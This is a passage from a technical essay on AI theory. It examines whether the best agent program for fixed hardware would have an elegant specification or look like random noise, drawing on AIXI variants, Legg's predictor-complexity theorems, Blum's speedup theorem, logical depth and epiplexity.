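All of these designs put the agent outside its environment, where it exchanges symbols with the world and nothing in the world can interfere with its computation. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) drops this assumption. They first combine Legg's measure of intelligence with Russell's bounded optimality to define the best self-modifying agent within given limits on time and memory. They note that this definition is uncomputable even though the agent it defines is computable. So the specification is elegant, but they have no procedure for finding the program it specifies.

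In their final definition, the environment itself computes the agent:

$$\pi^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The programmers choose only π₁, the agent's initial program, which can have at most l bits. After that, the world determines what happens to those bits, with probabilities given by ρ. The utility function u scores the resulting history, and γ sets how much each moment counts. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected score. The formula needs no time limit, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets.

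Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells and scores a point for every time step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the agent may have to detect and avoid them. If the patch is 10 by 10 cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible agents, or about 10³⁰. We cannot tell from the definition which agent is best, or whether anyone would recognise a detector or steering mechanism in it.

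Orseau and Ring admit that their equation is hard to solve, mainly because people know too little about ρ, the universe they live in. Wyeth and Hutter think the definition assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Can an embodied AIXItl lose to a simpler program?

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* that AIXItl can lose to other bounded programs once it runs on a computer inside its environment. In one of his games, a robot carries cargo worth $1 and another agent, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a simple program that commits the robot to dropping its cargo. A small hand-written program can write that program into its own memory, but AIXItl cannot, however large it is and however long it trains, because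 it controls only the register that holds its next action, not its own code.

In another game, the robot and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. The robot could get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a lot of computation. Omega can sense heat, and if the robot's computer warms up, Omega defects and both get 1. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every situation, so its computer always warms up and Omega defects.

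Several readers disagreed with Soares. One pointed out that the small program wins because its designer knew the rules of the game, an advantage AIXItl lacked. Another blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot, and said the designer could change it so that AIXItl's outputs also wrote to the other registers. The same reader added that people would fail too, since nobody can stop their brain from giving off heat. A third proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine. Its output would be a complete new program, which the robot would run before restoring AIXItl from a backup.

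Soares replied that if AIXItl can overwrite its own code, it may stop following the AIXI equations after the first step, and the proofs about its behaviour no longer apply. He also did not think human failure justified lowering the standard for an ideal agent. He concluded only that building general intelligence involves more than finding better approximations of AIXI.

The virtual machine may solve the trading game, but it does not solve the heat problem, because AIXItl still has to run its search before it can choose a program. Wyeth's claim assumes fixed input and output channels, and both games depend on information that leaks through other routes. If the definition of "best" excludes those routes, the games do not count against AIXItl. But real computers give off heat, so the best program under that definition may not be the best in practice.

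### Running, training and judging

A specification of intelligence can be something to run, a training objective for other systems, or a standard for judging them. It is worth running only if the machine has enough computing power, which rules out AIXItl and the fastest algorithm. A training objective must take little computation per example, but it can be useful even if no system ever reaches the optimum. A standard for judging systems can be useful even if people can only estimate the score.

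Legg-Hutter intelligence is a standard of this last kind. Hutter reports that researchers have used approximations of it to rank systems of limited intelligence. He also set up a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, reasoning that good compression requires good prediction and that file size can therefore serve as a proxy for one aspect of intelligence. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to scoring software by itself. He argues that only the whole system can have a meaningful score, because the same program can behave differently on a different interpreter and its success also depends on the environment. Wyeth's claim partly meets this objection because it fixes the hardware.

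Next-token training with log loss, which came up in the discussion of Wyeth's post, is the best example of an elegant specification that works as a training objective. Whether it approximates Solomonoff induction depends on what one compares. The inequality for ξ shows that the total log loss of Solomonoff induction is at most a constant worse than that of any computable predictor. The training process is such a predictor, because it predicts each token of a text before learning from it. If its code takes up 100 kilobytes, the constant is about 800,000 bits, or less than a millionth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens. So Solomonoff induction would predict the training text about as well as the network did while learning from it, or better.

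A network cannot predict everything that Solomonoff induction can, because it does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Consider a long string of bits from a cryptographic random-number generator that starts from a secret 128-bit key. A short program containing the key prints the whole string, so Solomonoff induction eventually predicts it almost perfectly. As far as anyone knows, no method that uses a feasible amount of computation can do better than guessing, so training a network on the string would not help.

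The two also treat simplicity differently. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs and keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The log loss does not favour short programs, and training produces a single set of weights, so any preference for simplicity has to come from the network's design and the training method. Bennett classifies AIXI as an approach that maximises simplicity and large language models as one that maximises scale, and he counts the models' need for large amounts of data as one of their main weaknesses. Sharing a standard of good prediction with Solomonoff induction therefore does not make the trained network a small copy of it.

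### When the predictor's own actions join the sequence

Text prediction becomes a problem about agents when the system's own outputs are part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter studied an idealized version of this problem. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as choices made from outside the world, like a video game player's. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction to predict actions and observations together, as one sequence with a single source.

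Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on an environment that copies each action back to the agent. A person would see the pattern at once, but they prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole series of copies shrinks to zero. The mixture that ordinary AIXI uses always gives the same series at least a fixed positive probability. Joint AIXI's predictor fails because it also models the actions, and an uncomputable sequence of actions can keep shifting weight towards hypotheses that are wrong about the copying.

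A small change partly fixes this. The probabilities Solomonoff induction gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but they do not know. Their negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so they leave open whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

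Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, reflective AIXI, in which the hypotheses can consult an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. This lets the agent consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI also has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. But the theory still assumes unbounded computation, which they call a serious limitation. Wyeth's technical work thus supports his view that elegant specifications exist, but it does not yet include a specification of the best program for a fixed machine.

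### Short programs that search for other programs

AIXI averages over all environment programs, AIXItl runs all short agent programs, and the fastest algorithm looks for proofs about programs. Orseau and Ring's definition picks the best initial program without saying how to find it. These specifications are short because they leave the details of intelligent behaviour to whichever program is selected, and they place almost no conditions on its structure. In AIXItl, for example, any program within the limits can be selected if it has a proof and the highest estimate, whether it is tidy or tangled.

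Hutter says that AIXI stores its knowledge "in some form not specified further". He suggests that people who analysed the programs AIXItl selects in realistic environments might recognise familiar methods from artificial intelligence or discover new ones, but he calls this pure speculation. Anyone can read the steps of AIXItl and explain what each one does, but to predict its next action, they would have to repeat its search or understand the program it selects.

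## Do theorems show that powerful predictors must be complex?

Solomonoff induction has a short definition, but no computer can run it. If a short program could match its generality on a real computer, Wyeth's claim would look doubtful. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no such program exists. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be roughly that complex.

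In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he labels "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", Wyeth argues that learning algorithms can start from a simple core but become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance. He relies on Legg's theorem, and also cites an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program. These results are sound, but they concern a program's length or speed, and a long program can still be easy to understand.

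### Always doing the opposite

Putnam published his argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to turn reasoning from evidence into a formal method. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a modern version. A universal predictor should be something a computer can run, and it should eventually predict any sequence that a computer can generate. Putnam showed that no predictor can meet both requirements.

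To see why, take any predictor that a computer can run and that gives a probability to each possible next bit. We can build a sequence by running the predictor at every step and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. The predictor's log loss on the sequence is at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than guessing, while a program written for this sequence has no loss. Averaging over all computable predictors avoids the problem only because, as Sterkenburg points out, a computer can't calculate the average.

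Legg added a measure of how complex the troublesome sequence is. His predictors only guess the next bit, and they have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor "can learn" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, however long that takes.

A predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last symbol it saw is wrong at every step on the sequence 101010... A slightly better predictor repeats the symbol from two places back, so it learns 101010... But if its first two guesses are 0, it is always wrong on 11001100... Any further improvement only changes which sequence the predictor always gets wrong.

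The sequence that defeats a predictor is about as simple as the predictor itself. A program can generate it by running the predictor on the sequence so far, flipping the guess, printing the result and repeating. If p is the predictor, ω is the sequence and c is the length of the extra instructions, then

$$K(\omega) \;\leq\; K(p) + c$$

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p. The constant c is the same for every predictor.

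### Why a general predictor has to be long

The main theorem takes one more step. Suppose p can learn every sequence whose complexity is at most n bits. It cannot learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be more than n. Putting the two inequalities together gives

$$n \;<\; K(\omega) \;\leq\; K(p) + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K(p) \;>\; n - c$$

If the extra instructions take 100 bits, for example, a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 9,900 bits.

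The word "every" is essential, because simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. A program that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then never makes another. In his thesis, Legg describes a short program that checks whether the symbols so far consist of an initial stretch followed by a repeating block and, if so, predicts that the block will continue. This program can learn a sequence that repeats a million random bits forever. No short program could print that sequence, but the predictor doesn't need to contain the million bits because it can read them from the data.

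### A powerful predictor that people can read

Legg also proved that the lower bound is nearly exact, by constructing a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n and whose own complexity satisfies

$$K(p) \;<\; n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1) + c'$$

where c′ is another constant. For n = 1,000, this comes to about 1,021 bits plus the constant.

The predictor contains a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits go on printing symbols forever. After seeing k symbols, it works as follows:

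1. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel.
2. Stop when h of them have each printed at least k + 1 symbols.
3. Keep the programs whose first k symbols match the ones seen so far.
4. Take the first of these in alphabetical order, and predict its next symbol. If there are none, guess 0.

Suppose three of the programs print forever, so h is 3, and their outputs begin 0000, 0101 and 0110. After the predictor reads 01, the last two programs still match the sequence but differ in their next symbol. That symbol rules out one of them, and the predictor uses the other for all later predictions.

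The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting for programs that have stopped printing but never halt, the same programs that make Solomonoff induction uncomputable. Even with h, it can stop waiting too early at first, if programs that later stop printing have already printed enough symbols to count towards the total. But there are only finitely many such programs, so once the sequence is longer than anything they print, only the h programs that print forever can reach the required length.

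There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so h fits into n + 1 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The rest of the predictor is a fixed set of instructions, so nearly all its complexity is in h. The lower bound applies to this predictor too, so h can't have a description much shorter than n bits. The digits of h would look random to a person.

This predictor is complex but easy to explain, so high complexity does not imply a tangled structure. It has four steps, each with a clear purpose, and one sentence describes what h counts. A person could not check that h has the right value, and would have to run the search to find out what the predictor guesses next. But anyone who understood the steps would know why it eventually stops making mistakes.

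Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", where "constructive" means that the theory amounts to an algorithm. This is true if "elegant" means short, with the theory's constants included in its length. It is less convincing if "elegant" means that people can follow how the theory works, because Legg's own predictor is a counterexample.

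The predictor does not refute Wyeth, because it could never be the best program for a real machine. For n = 1,000, it has to run more than 10³⁰¹ programs before each guess. Wyeth could argue that the predictor's instructions can be simple only because it searches so many programs, and that a program with little time would have to use its bits in a less orderly way. Legg's theorem neither supports nor contradicts this argument, because it assumes unlimited time.

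### What changes when time is limited

Legg notes that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, memory or other resources, as long as flipping a bit adds little to the measured complexity. The sequence that contradicts a predictor takes slightly more time per symbol to generate than the predictor takes to guess. A predictor therefore cannot learn all the sequences generated by programs slightly longer and slower than itself.

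However, if complexity is measured by length and running time together, a predictor can be complex because it is slow rather than long. Legg gives a short predictor that can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, apart from some early exceptions, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. After 50 symbols, this takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years on a machine that executes 10¹⁸ steps a second. The same method works with much larger limits, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

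So the only sequences that require a long predictor, when its time is unlimited, are practically impossible to compute. Legg constructs one by combining all predictors shorter than n bits into a single predictor that always follows whichever of them has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each term of the sequence is chosen to differ from this combined predictor's prediction. The short predictor with the fewest mistakes therefore always gets the next term wrong, so every short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes.

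Nobody needs to predict such a sequence in practice. Forecasting the weather or the next word of a text involves only a tiny fraction of the sequences that programs of a given length can generate. A predictor can do very well on those while failing on most of the others. These tasks may need complex predictors for other reasons, such as the number of facts involved, but Legg's theorem does not show that they do.

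The argument is more relevant to fixed hardware if the predictor has no more time than the processes it predicts. Suppose the predictor and the programs that generate the sequences all have the same limit on steps per symbol, ignoring the few steps needed to flip a bit. A short predictor then can't compensate by running longer. By the same proof, a predictor that can learn every sequence generated within the limit by programs of up to n bits must be about n bits long. This result is still about length and still requires success on every sequence. Legg thought that restricting both the sequences and the predictors might be the only reasonable way forward, and that it might also be necessary to consider how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected the analysis to be much harder.

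He also extended his conclusions to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the results of their actions. Wyeth applies the theorem to language models on the grounds that people care about how well the finished, complicated model learns from the text they give it, not how well its simple training algorithm does. This fits the theorem, since training can add a great deal of information from data to a short program. But the theorem shows only that a sufficiently general predictor must be complex. It gives no reason to think that a complex predictor is general, and nobody has shown that language models can learn every sequence up to any high level of complexity.

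### Unprovable is not unintelligible

Legg also proved a limit on what formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, can establish about powerful predictors. If a formal system proves only true statements and can express the claim that a given predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then above some value of n it cannot prove this claim for any predictor, although the claim is true of infinitely many.

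The proof uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order. When it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, it prints that predictor and stops. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search instructions and the number n. Suppose the axioms and instructions take 900 bits, and n is 2,000, which takes about 19 bits to write down. If the search succeeded, those 919 bits would completely describe the predictor. But a predictor that general must have a complexity of nearly 2,000 bits. The search therefore can't succeed, so no such proof exists.

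The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Legg estimated that the threshold for n would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concluded that researchers cannot discover the most powerful predictors through mathematical analysis, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental.

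But people can understand a program without being able to prove that it is powerful. The predictor that contains h has the same four steps for n = 2,000 as for n = 10, so its method is no harder to understand. Legg's construction proves that the predictor works if h is correct. The only part that can't be proved in the formal system is that a particular 2,000-bit number is the correct h.

People can also prove that a program works without understanding how it works. Suppose a small neural network takes 20 bits as input and should report whether they satisfy some rule. If a computer checks all 1,048,576 possible inputs and the network answers each one correctly, that proves the network is correct, even if nobody can explain what any of its neurons do.

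Narrower guarantees can still be proved for sequences of any complexity. The short program that looks for repeating blocks provably learns every sequence that eventually repeats, including the one with a million random bits. If the tasks on a fixed machine form a finite list, each with a time limit, a proof of which program is best always exists, because one could in principle run every program on every task. For a machine with 8 megabytes of program memory, that proof would be far too long for anyone to carry out, so the best program could be easy to read without anyone knowing it was the best.

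### Problems with no fastest program

Blum's speedup theorem, from 1967, concerns speed instead of generality. For any speedup, however large, there is a function such that, for every program that computes it, another program computes it faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs (van Emde Boas, *Ten Years of Speedup*, 1975).

Sheffield's *asymptotes in asymptotics* (2023) explains a version in which the faster program takes only about the square root of the slower program's time. The proof constructs an artificial problem whose answer, 0 or 1, depends only on the length of the input. It lists all programs alphabetically, then sets the answer for one input length at a time.

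To set the correct answer for length s, the construction runs each program i on the list, from 1 to s, for up to 2^(2^(s−i)) steps. If any finish within their limits, it takes the first one it has not already contradicted and makes the correct answer the opposite of that program's answer. A program that finishes in time can be passed over only when the construction contradicts an earlier program instead, which happens at most i − 1 times for program i. If program i keeps finishing within its limit, it will therefore eventually give a wrong answer. So any correct program must be slow, but programs further down the list can be faster because their limits are lower.

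The obvious way to solve the problem is to repeat the whole construction, and running the first few programs takes nearly all of the time. Because the construction contradicts each program at most once, a faster solution can store a small table that lists, for each of the first k programs, whether the construction ever contradicts it, at what input length, and the correct answer there. It then doesn't need to run those k programs. For inputs of length 10, and ignoring constant factors, the time limit falls from 2⁶⁴ steps with four programs in the table to 2³² (about 4 billion) with five and 65,536 with six. Every program that solves the problem is on the list, and a solution with a large enough table runs faster than it does.

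The right table always exists, but no general method can find or check it, because that would require knowing whether the construction will ever contradict a particular program. Van Emde Boas says newcomers to the proof tend to overlook this and think the proof gives them a way to speed programs up.

He also describes a way to replace the table with a single number, much like Legg's h, which is how many of the first k programs the construction will ever contradict. The solution runs the slow programs until it has counted that many contradictions, then stops running them. This version is small but remains slow up to some unknown input length, while the version with the table is fast on practically all inputs but has an unpredictable size. Van Emde Boas cites a theorem by C. P. Schnorr showing that, for large enough speedups, no computable formula can limit both the size of the faster program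 and the number of inputs on which it is still slow.

A comment under Wyeth's essay aptly describes Blum's speedup as replacing a long computation with "a look up table full of uncomputable data". The theorem supports Wyeth's view that better programs can need more and more information. But in this proof the information is a list of separate facts, and anyone who understands the problem can say what each entry means. As with h, people can explain the number or table without being able to compute it.

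Blum's theorem may also have little to do with useful tasks. Van Emde Boas mentions the objection that a speedup is worthless if it begins only with inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), researchers widely believe that no natural problem behaves like Blum's. For many problems, checking an answer is much faster than finding one. Leonid Levin's search method gives a program for these problems whose speed is within a constant factor of the fastest possible.

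Sheffield uses matrix multiplication as an example. Multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, takes a lot of work, but checking a proposed answer C is quick. A program can multiply a random list of numbers v by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times v. Repeating this a few times makes an undetected error unlikely. If the program can use random numbers this way, Levin's method gives an algorithm for multiplying matrices that is optimal up to a constant factor, though that factor still matters on fixed hardware.

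A weaker kind of speedup occurs in a more natural problem, which is to decide whether a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) leaves any string out. Van Emde Boas reports work by Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer on patterns that include an operation for repeating a part twice. Any program that solves this problem needs an enormous amount of memory on some infinite family of inputs, while another program needs very little on the same inputs. The proof starts with an artificial problem in which the better program first checks whether the input belongs to a certain easily recognised family. If so, it answers immediately, and otherwise it runs the old program.

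Each improvement of this kind adds a special case. A program with thousands of special cases would be long and inelegant, but a person could read the cases one at a time, unless the best program saved space by using the same instructions for several cases.

The endless improvements in Blum's theorem need unlimited inputs and room for ever larger tables, so a machine with finite memory still has a best program. Every fact this program stores takes up memory it could have used for instructions or working space. Blum's theorem does not determine how the best program would divide that memory, or whether it would keep facts and instructions separate.

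## Would the best program look like random noise?

The main reason to expect the best program to look random is that a program that fills its machine's memory has no room for waste. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth argues that a maximally compressed object looks like noise because nobody can compress it further. Insofar as understanding is compression, he pictures acquiring deep knowledge as packing a brain with something that looks like white noise from the outside but is "executable noise" to the right machine.

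Wyeth points to a talk by Hutter on the technological singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds inside a computer. Its members would have reasons to compress information, such as saving memory, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter concludes that the society may look more and more like noise to outside observers. His argument is about a whole society, not the source code of one agent.

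The mathematical fact behind both remarks has a short proof, which Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, gives in a blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Let p\* be the shortest program that prints some output x, and suppose a program q prints p\*. Adding the instruction "now run what you have printed" to q gives another program that prints x. If the instruction takes c bits, the new program has ℓ(q) + c bits, and it can't be shorter than p\*. This holds for every such q, so

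$$K(p^*) \;\geq\; \ell(p^*) - c$$

If p\* is a million bits long and the instruction takes 200 bits, nobody can compress p\* by more than 200 bits.

The proof applies to the shortest program for a given output. The best agent program only has to fit in memory, so it doesn't have to be the shortest program for its output. Wyeth's conclusion therefore needs a further argument that the best program wouldn't waste memory. Suppose a program fills 8 megabytes, and one of those megabytes repeats material found elsewhere in it. Removing the repeats would free almost a megabyte for chess openings or facts about the world. If the additions raised the agent's score, the original program was not the best.

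This argument works only if more knowledge would raise the score, and if the machine has enough time and working memory to reconstruct the missing material when it needs it. It also rules out only patterns that the machine can exploit. If a pattern would take a trillion years to unpack, it can't save any memory in practice, so the best program may well contain it.

### A short description of the best program

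The definition of the best program usually provides a pattern of this kind. Suppose a computer can work out the exact score of any program on the machine. This is possible if, for example, there are finitely many tasks, each has a time limit, and all the probabilities and rewards are fractions. The following procedure then prints a best program:

1. List every string of n bits in alphabetical order, where n is the size of the program memory.
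2. Simulate the machine running each string as a program on all the tasks, and work out its score.
3. Print the first program with the highest score.

This exhaustive search always finishes. It needs to contain only a simulator of the machine, the tasks and scoring rule, the number n and a few instructions, so

$$K(l_{\text{opt}}) \;\leq\; K(M) + K(V) + K(n) + c$$

K(M) is the length of the shortest description of the machine, and K(V) is the length of the shortest description of the tasks and scoring rule. For 8 megabytes of program memory, n is about 67 million, which takes only a few dozen bits to write down. If the full description, including n, takes 100 kilobytes, the best program has a complexity of at most 800,000 bits, or about 1.2% of its length. The program is therefore highly compressible, so the claim that it would look like random noise is false in the strict sense.

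This objection does not seem to have been published in this form, but it follows from standard facts. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the closely related point that a program cannot output another program whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant.

The same principle applies to Wyeth's picture of a short learning algorithm that modifies itself until it looks like noise. If the algorithm learned only from its own calculations, anyone could describe the resulting "noise" by giving the original algorithm and the number of steps it had run. Only outside information, such as training data or random numbers, could make it much more complex than that.

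The objection is weaker when the tasks take a lot of information to describe. The rules of chess are short, so a test of chess skill has a short description, but a test of general knowledge has to contain the answers. If the answers take up a gigabyte, the bound is far larger than the 8-megabyte program and places no limit on its complexity. The best program might then be incompressible because it was full of tightly packed facts, but it could still be readable once unpacked, like any compressed file.

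### Short to state, slow to unpack

No real computer could test every program that fits into 8 megabytes. Time-bounded complexity takes such limits into account by counting only programs that finish within t steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps} \,\}$$

If the time limit t is just long enough to copy out the best program bit by bit, the program's time-bounded complexity may be close to the full 67 million bits. Once t is long enough for the exhaustive search, the complexity is at most 800,000 bits. Despite the objection, one can still make the weaker claim that the complexity stays close to 67 million bits for every t that is feasible in practice. If that is right, no fast procedure would print the program from a description much shorter than the program itself.

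Strings with this property exist. Charles Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* describes an algorithm that simulates every computation of fewer than 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string that these computations are very unlikely to produce. Here "very unlikely" means that a program chosen by coin tosses would have less than a 2^(−N/2) chance of printing the string within the time limit. The chances for all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) strings can reach that threshold. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits, so some must fall below it.

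For N = 10,000, the algorithm might take 1,000 bits to write down. But any other program of up to 5,000 bits that prints the string must also run for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, since a faster one would by itself make the string too likely. So the string can't be compressed below half its length if it must be decompressed in a realistic amount of time.

Bennett's algorithm selects the string because it has no short and fast description. The best agent is the program with the highest score, and nobody has proved that it lacks such a description. Some best programs have one, such as a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses on a laptop. Training can produce large and capable programs from short descriptions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its trained network takes up megabytes, but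 the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short. Running the algorithm took thousands of chip-hours, a large but feasible amount of computation.

Bennett's own measure, logical depth, is about how much computation it must have taken to produce an object. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett treats each program that prints an object as a possible explanation of its origin. A program that can be compressed by s bits is a poor explanation because it contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions, so a deep object has no plausible quick origin.

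A string of coin tosses is shallow, because a program that contains a copy of it can print it quickly, and that program can't be compressed. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, and the known short programs that print them are slow, but nobody has proved that no short program can print them quickly.

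If only a vast search could find the best program, it would probably be deep, unlike noise, which is shallow. Its code would contain evidence of a very long computation, but a reader with limited time might be unable to tell it from noise. Bennett also proves that a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. Any quick design method that started from shallow materials would therefore be unlikely to produce the best program if that program were sufficiently deep.

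Some objects have short descriptions that unpack quickly but are hard to find. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it takes a lot of computation to get from the object to a nearly shortest program for it. An encrypted message can be cryptic, because a short program containing the original text and the key can print the message quickly, but a reader who has only the encrypted text can't find that program. The best agent's code might also be cryptic, in which case there could be a simple idea behind it that nobody would ever recover by reading the code.

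The strict noise claim is also difficult to confirm. Bennett points out that a short program that prints a string proves the string is not random, but that in general people can't prove a string is random.

### When no computer can work out the score

Legg-Hutter intelligence is uncomputable because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. The second step of the search is therefore impossible, so the bound on the best program's complexity no longer follows. For the same reason, the bound does not apply to busy beaver programs, which run longer than any others of their size before halting.

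A comment under Wyeth's essay suggests that useful noise in such a program might look like the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a computer will eventually halt if coin tosses supply its program. These digits are incompressible, and Bennett describes them as a maximally compressed form of the information needed to determine which programs halt. A limited version of Solomonoff induction could store some of them, run more and more programs until the share that had halted matched the stored digits, and use the time this took as its time limit. Each extra digit would, on average, halve the total weight of the programs that the method handles badly.

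An agent that stored these digits would contain noise that was both real and useful. But Bennett notes that the constant is extremely inefficient to use. To use 100 binary digits, a machine would have to run programs of up to 100 bits, of which there are about 10³⁰, until nearly all those that ever halt had halted. An agent on fixed hardware could benefit from a few dozen digits at most.

An uncomputable score also makes little difference if a nearly best program is good enough. Suppose the measure is modified slightly to include environments that may stop responding and to cut off rewards once they add up to 1. An agent's exact score is still uncomputable, but a computer can produce estimates that rise towards it, as with Solomonoff induction. A search program can then be given the first 100 binary digits of the highest score of any n-bit program. It keeps improving its estimates for all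 n-bit programs until one estimate comes within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the recorded number, and then prints the corresponding program.

The printed program scores within about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of the maximum, and its description is only about 100 bits longer than it would be if the score were computable. The best program might still be incompressible, but its advantage over the highly compressible printed program would be far too small to measure.

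### Spare memory and scarce time

When the top programs differ only in unused memory, the search prints the one with zeros there, because it comes first in alphabetical order. A top program picked at random would almost certainly have incompressible filler there instead, so a typical winner may look random in its unused memory.

Genomes contain something similar. Bennett mentions DNA that codes for no protein, and proteins that differ by several per cent between species but appear to do the same job. He concludes that a sizeable part of the genome records "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently. The randomness in those parts shows how little the organism's needs constrain them.

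The argument about waste also assumes that memory is scarcer than time. If time is scarcer, the best program will use spare memory to save steps, and this tends to add patterns. For example, a program can count the ones in a 64-bit number with a simple loop that checks each bit in turn, which takes 64 rounds. A faster program stores a table with the count for each of the 256 possible bytes, splits the number into eight bytes, and adds up their entries. The table takes 256 bytes, but it is patterned enough that one line of code can generate it.

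Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, similarly trade memory for speed. They often copy the body of a short loop several times so that the processor doesn't have to jump back to the start after every round. An ordinary compressor would easily detect the copies, but removing them would slow the program down and free memory it may not need.

Compression saves scarce memory, but unpacking the code takes time. If unpacking takes one step per byte, an agent that must act every million steps can't unpack 8 megabytes before each action. It could unpack everything once at startup, but the unpacked code, with its patterns, would then occupy working memory. Only the stored file would look like noise, not the running program, and "source code" could refer to either.

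### Random to whom?

Whether a program looks random also depends on what the reader uses to decode it. After Bennett's talk, an audience member asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that a computer with the whole genome built in could not fairly be called simple. Wyeth's claim is about fixed hardware, which need not be simple. If the processor had a decompressor built into its circuits, even tidy programs would look like noise to anyone who did not know how the decompressor worked.

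Bennett also gives an example of two random-looking strings that reveal a pattern only when compared. It starts with a patterned string x and a string r of coin tosses of the same length. A third string, y, has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Either r or y alone is indistinguishable from coin tosses, but comparing them bit by bit in the same way recovers x. Someone who examined only half of a highly structured program could therefore find only noise.

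Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computation the reader can do. They consider a source of data X and all the programs P that can assign a probability to each possible output within a time limit T. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

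The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the model. At the minimum, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the reader can extract, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, the part the reader cannot predict.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is a very short one that treats all outputs as equally likely. The alternating string from earlier has little of either. The output of a cryptographic generator has low time-bounded complexity, because a short, fast program containing the secret key can print it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a reader without the key, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist and applies to readers whose computing time grows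 no faster than some power of the key length.

They also ran an experiment with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

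| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the model quickly learned to predict perfectly | low | low |
| 30 | the model made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | the model kept improving with more computation | medium | high |

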